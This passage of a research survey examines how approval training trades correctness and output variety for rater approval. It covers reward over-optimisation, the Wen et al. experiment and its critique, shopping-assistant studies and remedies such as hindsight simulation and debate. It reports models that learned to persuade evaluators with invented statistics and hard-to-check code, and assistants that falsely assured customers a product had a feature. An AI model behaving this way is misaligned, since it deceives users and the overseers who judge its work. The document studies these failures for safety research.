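To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then tested whether people rated the more probable answer as more helpful, using probabilities from two base models. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. One standard deviation of extra familiarity multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by between 1.4 and 1.5. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

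This is good evidence that raters favour text to which base models assign high probability, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and clear prose may also be easier for a model to predict. The regressions had no term for clarity or length, so α may partly reflect real merit.

The estimates also cannot go straight into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly would make γ about 6.7. For 200-token answers, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total, which makes γ only about 1.03. Even that small exponent has an effect, because whole answers differ greatly in probability. If one 200-token answer has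 an average log-probability per token 0.1 higher than another's, the bias multiplies its existing odds over the other by about 1.8.

In a simpler check, *Verbalized Sampling* compared five base models with the choices recorded in four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 made the choices in one dataset, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. The check did not control for answer quality.

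If the bias is real, it is systematic, so collecting more votes will not average it away. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward could contain it and that such effects persist as the preference data grow. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name, which changes the prompt instead of the training by asking the model for several answers with their probabilities.

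*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether training makes a language model favor the kind of text it has learned to write, which could make matters worse when the model replaces a human rater. The study used two families of small open models, with the copies released after each training stage, and had each model judge which of two short stories was better. By the central estimates, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story had grown by as much as one percentage point over its base model's. The data could not rule out growth of about five points for the most dissimilar pairs.

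Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order in which the stories appeared. When asked which text was more creative, the trained judges also no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. This failure has little to do with familiar wording, but it would make a reward based on that judge's creativity judgments useless.

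### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Training can remove variety even if raters have no bias at all. When people simply disagree, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the optimum greatly over-represents the majority. If a fraction p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the fitted reward gap is log(p/(1−p)). Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives the factor by which the odds of A change:

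(p / (1−p))^(1/β)

The starting model gives the two answers about the president in 2006 equally often. Raters prefer the one with dates 60% of the time, or 1.5 times as often as the other. With β at 1, the trained model also gives that answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

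| Raters who prefer A | A after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues use a geometry problem to explain why this could matter for useful contributions. Suppose 60% of the answers that raters prefer use classical geometric arguments and 40% use coordinates, and a particular hard problem can be solved only with coordinates. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. If the split were 98/2 instead, the chance would be about 18%, so the user would probably never see the solution even though the model could produce it.

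The same sharpening is useful when the disagreement comes from carelessness. If one answer is better and each rater spots this 60% of the time, a model that gives it 98% of the time is as accurate as a majority vote of 101 such raters. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. But the reward model receives only the 60% split, not the reason for it, so training removes the minority answer just as thoroughly when raters have a settled difference in taste as when they vote carelessly about a fact.

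Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because a single setting controls both how closely the model follows its starting point and how varied its answers are. They propose splitting the penalty in two so that developers can adjust variety separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. In the formula, lowering β, the penalty's weight, always concentrates the model further on the highest-scoring answers, so the pressure does come from the reward. Only the penalty limits that pressure, and its effect is weak at the usual settings.

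### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, a language model that can represent any set of probabilities, and training that reaches the optimum. The formula also treats each prompt separately.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model produces. If training draws 16 answers to a prompt, a one-in-a-thousand answer has a 1.6% chance of being among them. The formula still predicts that its probability will rise to 5%, but a real training run may never sample it. On the other hand, training may have effects across prompts that the formula leaves out, because all prompts share one network. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on problems where raters notice mistakes may also check it on problems where they don't, and flattery could spread in the same way.

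Real models can also lose more variety than the formula predicts. Dymetman analyses rewards that are 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. As β shrinks, the ideal result approaches the starting model with its invalid outputs removed and the valid ones kept in their original proportions. But a network may be unable to represent that result, and memorising a few valid outputs is much easier.

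Dymetman's toy example has 27 possible sequences of three symbols, of which the nine that begin and end with the same symbol are valid. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so the easiest way for it to produce a valid sequence is to repeat one symbol throughout. At a β of 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at 0.1 it puts 97% on just one. Collapse also occurred at small β with a more flexible model that could have represented the ideal distribution. The reward in this example checks validity perfectly, so this kind of narrowing is not specific to human approval.

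The penalty does little to discourage such a collapse because, as *ARMOR* (2026) explains, it penalizes a model for giving answers that were unlikely at the start, but not directly for abandoning answers that were likely. Suppose a model keeps only a set of answers that made up a tenth of its original output, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. The KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, so at a β of 0.1 the penalty is equivalent to losing 0.23 in reward. If raters prefer the kept answers 56% of the time, that is enough to offset the penalty.

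Raising β also has a drawback. In training on mathematics with checkable rewards, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a larger penalty delayed collapse but left accuracy well below that of the paper's own method. Dymetman notes that some recent work on long reasoning drops the penalty entirely. Without it, a model that always gives the same top-scoring answer and a model that varies among many top-scoring answers do equally well on the objective, so which one results depends on how the training happens to proceed.

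Developers also tend to stop approval training early, because of the over-optimisation that Karpathy described. A 60% preference may then end up well below 98%, though it may exceed 98% if the run collapses.

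## Training experiments that measure approval and correctness separately

The mathematics gives the direction of change once researchers know the raters' preferences, but not how often people prefer wrong answers to right ones or how much training widens the gap between approval and correctness. To measure these, researchers need tasks with known answers, so that they can train a model on approval and then check its work independently.

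*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, reported that RLHF made small models better at convincing people but hardly any better at their tasks. Other researchers later reran part of the experiment and traced much of the effect to flaws in the set-up.

### Three scores for one answer

Wen and colleagues distinguished three scores for each output. They measured true correctness against a known answer or a full set of tests. Human judgement recorded whether a person with limited time believed the output was correct. The training reward, the only score that training acts on directly, automatically imitated that person's judgement. They expected this reward to have the same weaknesses as human judgement, so a model that exploited it would also fool people.

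The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Panels of three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the correct answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate earlier arguments, then trained two versions with reinforcement learning. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to 8,525 human judgements of arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

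The programming task used problems from APPS, which have 34 unit tests each on average. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Too few human ratings of programs existed to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues first watched people evaluate code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues based the training reward on this habit. A 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek received 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

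Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the question-answering outputs, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, so an evaluator who approved a wrong answer probably believed it was right and didn't just like it.

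### More approval, hardly more correct answers

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions or problems for each task. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely improved.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences (questions) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific judgements (questions) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
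| Two easy tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training raised evaluators' approval of these wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward, and their approval of the wrong programs by 18.3 points. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts became less accurate than chance. The programmers kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

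The wrong answers were harder to catch after training. Before, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Trained arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with an argument about open-access publishing. Programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. For one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but every test its evaluator wrote. The starting model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout let the evaluator find the mistake.

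Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. These models became more accurate, but their approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, their explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval would therefore have chosen the less accurate one. This is evidence of a recognition limit, at least for evaluators in a hurry.

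### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the published code for the reading task. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, before giving it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from them. The language model therefore usually had to guess, and its accuracy before reinforcement learning was about 52% on questions with two options, little better than chance. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so the reward could depend only on how plausible the argument sounded.

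Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with general preferences. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, and switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering, and marked which of its quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

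Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model and prompts with the story cut and hidden as before. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and one of the other changes must have stopped the decline, though they did not work out which. They reran one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation.

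Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that hiding the story from the reward model imitated real raters, who have no time to check long texts, and that many developers cut long inputs. They also pointed out that they had never explicitly rewarded deception.

Their point about raters has some merit. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, and the evaluators had three. But the evaluators could at least search the passage, which the reward model could not do. The limits of raters also don't justify cutting the language model's own input. The 2024 paper presented its method as standard practice without mentioning either choice.

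The human results still show that training can raise approval through persuasion when it can't raise accuracy, but not that RLHF usually works this way. In the repaired version, where the reward was still learned from human preferences, training improved accuracy once the model could find the answer and its judge could check it.

The programming result is less damaged, though the code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. A different difficulty is that the reward came from two unit tests and involved no human approval. The reward was checkable, but the check was very weak, and Wen and colleagues chose it because it resembled hasty human judgement. Developers who train on a few easy tests for convenience could get equally misleading programs.

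### An assistant with the facts in front of it

The models in the reading task mostly lacked the information they needed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that had it. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise customers, who were played by a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant saw a table of three products with their prices and features, while the customer saw at most the prices. The customer asked about a feature, such as an 8K screen, and then bought one product or none. It then gave feedback by comparing the service with that in another conversation.

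Each purchase also received a score for its real value. Buying a product without the requested feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. As the assistant trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily, but the real value of purchases fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing.

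In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what these trained models told customers about the cheapest product. When the table showed that the product lacked the requested feature, the 8-billion-parameter model claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the table left the feature unspecified, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model had become less likely to report the facts to a customer, although its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it had not become much worse at identifying them.

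Here the model gave a pleasing answer instead of a correct one that it could have given. But the simulated customer rewarded the false answer because it could not see the table and so could not tell that the answer was false. Both papers used the same trained models, so their results are not independent, and none of the training feedback came from people.

### When the reward model stops tracking its raters

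Even if raters judge well, a reward model may learn the wrong criteria from their choices. Training a language model too much against that reward model then leads to over-optimisation, in which the scores rise while the answers get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this precisely by replacing people with a model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of those choices. They then optimised answers against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model, which cost much less than asking people.

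The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted to the results. The change in the gold score was approximately

best-of-N selection: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-N reaches its peak gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero, although the smaller reward model's score may still be rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

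More data and larger reward models generally improved the outcome, but reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result.

Random errors in the reward do not explain the fall in true quality on their own. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in reward is then a gain in quality, so quality still rises with the reward. For quality to fall, there must be another kind of error, such as one that increasingly raises the scores of bad answers in the range that optimisation reaches.

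Quality does not always rise and then fall when a model is trained on a flawed reward. A reward that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, while other flaws can make quality decline from the start.

In the legal experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, out of a planned 476, while the proxy reward rose. By the end, on a separate set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

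Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that DPO and similar methods follow nearly the same curve as reinforcement learning. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Developers can repeatedly collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

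#### What more comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They derived a limit that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is too small, training leaves improvement unused, and if it is much larger than log M, training risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

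The square root of a logarithm comes from choosing the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9. Comparisons help a model choose among candidates, so their returns diminish similarly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test hardly separates the two, but one with gains proportional to M explained only 57.1%. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, they would be only about a quarter larger with 300,000 comparisons than with 3,000.

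This slow growth is a practical limit, but it doesn't stop at any fixed level. It also isn't evidence about raters' blind spots, because these experiments define the gold model as correct. As with the over-trained summarisation models, the gold score falls when training fails to capture what raters approve of, so critics are wrong to blame the fall on people's taste.

### Jargon, length and the votes behind them

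Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured people's preferences separately from what reward models had learned about them. They studied five features of language-model writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again to remove the exaggeration. Comparing these two versions kept the effects of rewriting from distorting the result. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

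Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial language models judged the same pairs. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, which they favoured far more than people did, but only about 15% of the time on lists. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model.

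The training data suggest how this could happen. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. Experts may use technical terms in answers that are good for other reasons, and a reward model can then wrongly give higher scores for the terms themselves, an error people don't make when they see the same answer with and without the jargon.

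The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but the commercial models chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A commercial model used as a judge may therefore reward flattery that human raters would not. The percentages are rough because there were only 100 pairs for each feature, and a model wrote the opinions used in the flattery test.

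Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by training the reward models on extra pairs of responses in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. Some of the style that critics attribute to human approval therefore comes from errors in the reward models, which developers can partly correct without changing the raters.

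Human votes can be unstable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded choices between texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some pairs may have been almost equally good, so this doesn't make the original choices meaningless. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved a reward model's signal but hardly changed its ordinary accuracy score, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage.

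Judgements about values can be especially sensitive to who gives them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that when the least consistent raters were removed, the majority view of whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. More votes from the same raters would not necessarily fix this, because their inconsistency was biased in particular directions.

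### Giving raters a better view

If raters reward wrong answers because they can't see what is wrong, developers can try to show them more. Liang and colleagues did this in the shopping experiment by delaying the feedback. After the simulated customer chose a product, a language model generated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the new television did not have an 8K screen. The customer then judged the service with this information. The researchers call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

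Assistants trained this way improved customer satisfaction and the real value of purchases. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely told the customer that two televisions had 8K screens, while the hindsight-trained assistant correctly said that none did. The same customer model gave better feedback once it had seen the outcome, which is strong evidence that the missing information caused the problem. In a separate online study, real users also got better results from the hindsight-trained assistant and were more satisfied with it.

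Although both models had trained only on shopping conversations, the effects extended to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Hindsight training improved results on it, while training on immediate feedback made them worse.

Hindsight simulation gives some of the benefits of a grounded reward without the wait for real consequences. But the simulated consequences have to be accurate. That is easy to ensure when a product table lists the screen resolution. For an untested alloy, the simulator would have to predict the outcome of the experiment, and its prediction might be wrong in the same way as the expert's. The method therefore helps most when the rater lacks facts that someone else already has.

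In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate as a way to inform a judge, using questions from QuALITY. Two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers before a judge who could not, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker models acting as judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas a more persuasive model misled people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In a debate, the judge also hears from an opposing model with a reason to expose false claims.

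Debate does not always work. It did not help people in an earlier study of QuALITY, Parrish and colleagues' *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Khan and colleagues' success also depended on the quotation checker, so some of the improvement may come from checking rather than argument. Chandna and colleagues used the same kind of checker in their repaired experiment.

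Leike proposed that a second model should point out suspected bugs. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI put this into practice in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), training a model to criticise code. For errors that occurred naturally in model-written programs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with it made this mistake less often than the critic alone. Wen and colleagues warn that few studies have tested such aids on the subtle, misleading errors that approval training may produce.

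They found one such gap. A method that reads a network's internal activity had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but a similar method did little better than chance on wrong programs from the model they had trained.

Another approach keeps the weak judge and relies on the stronger model to learn more than the judge's labels contain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) tested this by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a method that let GPT-4 stick to its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. A model can therefore outperform the judge that labelled its training data. The results were much weaker for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does.

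Rubrics give the judge more specific questions, but they still fail if the judge can't tell when an answer meets a criterion only superficially. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an example from Wahi (2026), who searched for better prompts using a score for the quality of a model's stated reasons. One prompt change raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

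### From small models to frontier work

Most of the language models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear whether larger ones would be more or less misleading. A more capable model can invent more convincing evidence, but it can also find the right answer more often and be rewarded for that instead. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by about the same amount, but both are tiny by current standards. The repaired reading experiment suggests that a model's ability relative to the difficulty of the task matters more than its size alone.

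For this reason, the original reading task may be more relevant to frontier research than to ordinary assistant training. The model was given a tenth of a story, and the reward model judging it had none of it. This resembles a model proposing an explanation that neither it nor its raters can yet test. In both cases, a convincing argument is easier to produce than a correct one. The comparison is speculative because a researcher can look for new evidence, while the model in the experiment could not recover the missing text.

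The time limit also restricts how far the results apply to other human judges. Readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers in QuALITY, so people can recognise them given enough time. The evaluators failed under a three-minute limit, which may be realistic for a user clicking on a preferred answer. Their failure is much weaker evidence about specialists who spend a week on a proof or a month repeating an experiment. A developer can pay for that kind of attention where it matters, but it costs far more per comparison, and the slow growth found by Aouad and colleagues makes buying many more hurried comparisons a poor substitute.

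These experiments require tasks with known answers, which least need human approval as a reward. A developer who has an answer key or unit tests can use those instead, as Wen and colleagues did in their control experiment. Approval is most useful for open-ended work without such tests, where researchers also have the hardest time discovering whether approval has misled them. They can approximate that situation by giving raters a hard problem and withholding its solution, but someone must already have solved the problem.

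## How much variety each training stage removes

A model can please its raters and pass every test but still have lost variety, giving one kind of answer where it used to give several. The mathematics predicts that approval training narrows the range of answers, but not by how much. To measure how much variety each training stage removes, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after that stage, and few developers release them.

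### Wording and content

Suppose a prompt asks for the last line of a story about a lost dog. One model gives these three endings:

- The dog came home on Sunday.
- On Sunday their missing pet returned.
- Sunday brought the lost hound back.

Another model gives these:

- The dog came home on Sunday.
- The dog never came home.
- The dog was asleep in the car.

Each set has 18 words. The first set uses 14 different words and the second only 11, so a measure that counts different words ranks the first model as more varied, although it told the same ending three times.

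To compare content, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. This distance is 0 for identical embeddings and about 1 for unrelated ones. Averaging the distances over all pairs of answers gives a score for the set. The three reunions might score 0.1, and the three different endings 0.5.

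The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities after each entry is divided by the number of answers. Three identical answers score 1, and three unrelated ones score 3. The set of reunions scores about 1.3 if every pair is 0.1 apart, and the other set scores about 2.4 if every pair is 0.5 apart.

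*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) compared such measures on a human-written version of this test, which Tevet and Berant published in 2021. Workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then picked one and reworded it five times. With the best possible cut-off, a count of distinct word sequences correctly distinguished the varied sets from the reworded ones 68–77% of the time, and embedding distance did so 79–90% of the time. Embedding distance is therefore the better guide to content, though imperfect. All these scores compare one model's answers to one prompt, so they can't show whether different companies' models resemble each other.

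### Three routes from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. One is the base model, and the other 12 come from three lines of further training.

The Think line produces a reasoning model. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning from other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs came next, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. The third line, RL-Zero, consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

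Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed embedding distance, as a share of the base model's distance.

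| Line | SFT | DPO | Checkable rewards | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

On average, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The true loss may be slightly larger, because matching the other models' settings meant running the base model with less randomness than its makers recommend, which lowered its variety score by about 11%.

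Word-level variety held steady or rose on many tasks. In story-writing, the Think line's word-level variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model's stories differed more in their words than in their content, like the first set of endings about the dog.

### How much of the loss approval explains

In both of the longer lines, SFT removed the most variety, even though it contains no approval reward. Approval training therefore can't be the only cause of the loss, and in the Think line it caused hardly any of it.

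Khoriaty and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the series. They had another language model read ten answers to a prompt in sequence, and measured variety by how hard the later answers were to predict from the earlier ones. They multiplied this by a plausibility score so that gibberish would not count as diverse. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.48 to 0.33 after SFT, then to 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after training on checkable rewards. SFT accounted for about three-quarters of the fall.

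Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep loss of variety to its SFT data, which came from two related teacher models. Those models write in a limited range of ways, and a model that imitates them learns that range. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment changed only the data. The Think and Instruct lines also differ in format, and SFT in the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model.

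In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the 62 percentage points of variety that SFT had left, and on six of the 15 tasks it removed more than SFT did. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, SFT removed 8% of the base model's variety and DPO removed 48%. DPO may look harmless in the Think line only because SFT had already removed most of the variety.

These figures don't measure human approval directly, because much of the preference data came from models. The Think line's pairs came from Delta Learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as preferred over a weaker model's. The Instruct line added pairs that a GPT model judged.

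An older experiment is more informative about the effect of people's choices. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. When given the same post repeatedly, the RLHF model produced much less varied summaries than the SFT model, both in wording and in embedding distance. A measure of how often each model's summaries contradicted one another showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF model's summaries higher, including those of news articles, which neither model had trained on.

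Kirk and colleagues saw no such loss of variety in models that followed general instructions, though they suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers. They also raised the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but variety fell further. The idealised formula is therefore a poor guide to this setting in practice. Their diversity comparison began with the SFT model, so it did not measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

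Training on human approval narrows a model's summaries, but it is one of several causes of lost variety. Training on checkable rewards can also reduce variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line, almost as much as the 39% that SFT had removed.

The 93% that RL-Zero kept is also less impressive because most of those models had changed little from the base model. On GSM8K they answered 50–61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. One RL-Zero model, which trained for longer on programming, improved greatly. About two-thirds of its programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, were correct, compared with under a fifth of the base model's. Its correct programs were less varied than the base model's (embedding distance 0.071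 against 0.123), although the two figures cover different problems.

### Lost mistakes and lost solutions

Some of the variety that training removes consists of errors, and losing them does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice on the tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones. The results for the finished Instruct model vary considerably by task.

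| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers only, base → Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 |
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 |

On HumanEval, variety among correct programs fell only a tenth as much as variety overall, so most of what disappeared was broken code. The ratio is about two-thirds on GSM8K and about nine-tenths on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower summary figures for these two, 57–64% for mathematics and 83% for IFEval, but the order is the same. The comparison is rough because the base model's correct answers come mostly from the problems that were easiest for it.

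Two solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same answer by different methods, and losing one of those methods matters only if some problem needs it. One way to check is to count the problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, before and after training. If training removed useful solutions, that number should fall.

| Task | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 76% | 81% | 79% |
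| Geometry | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| TruthfulQA | 29% | 20% | 19% |

In mathematics, the finished models solved more problems in 16 attempts than the base model did, even though their attempts were less varied. There may still be some problems that only the base model could solve.

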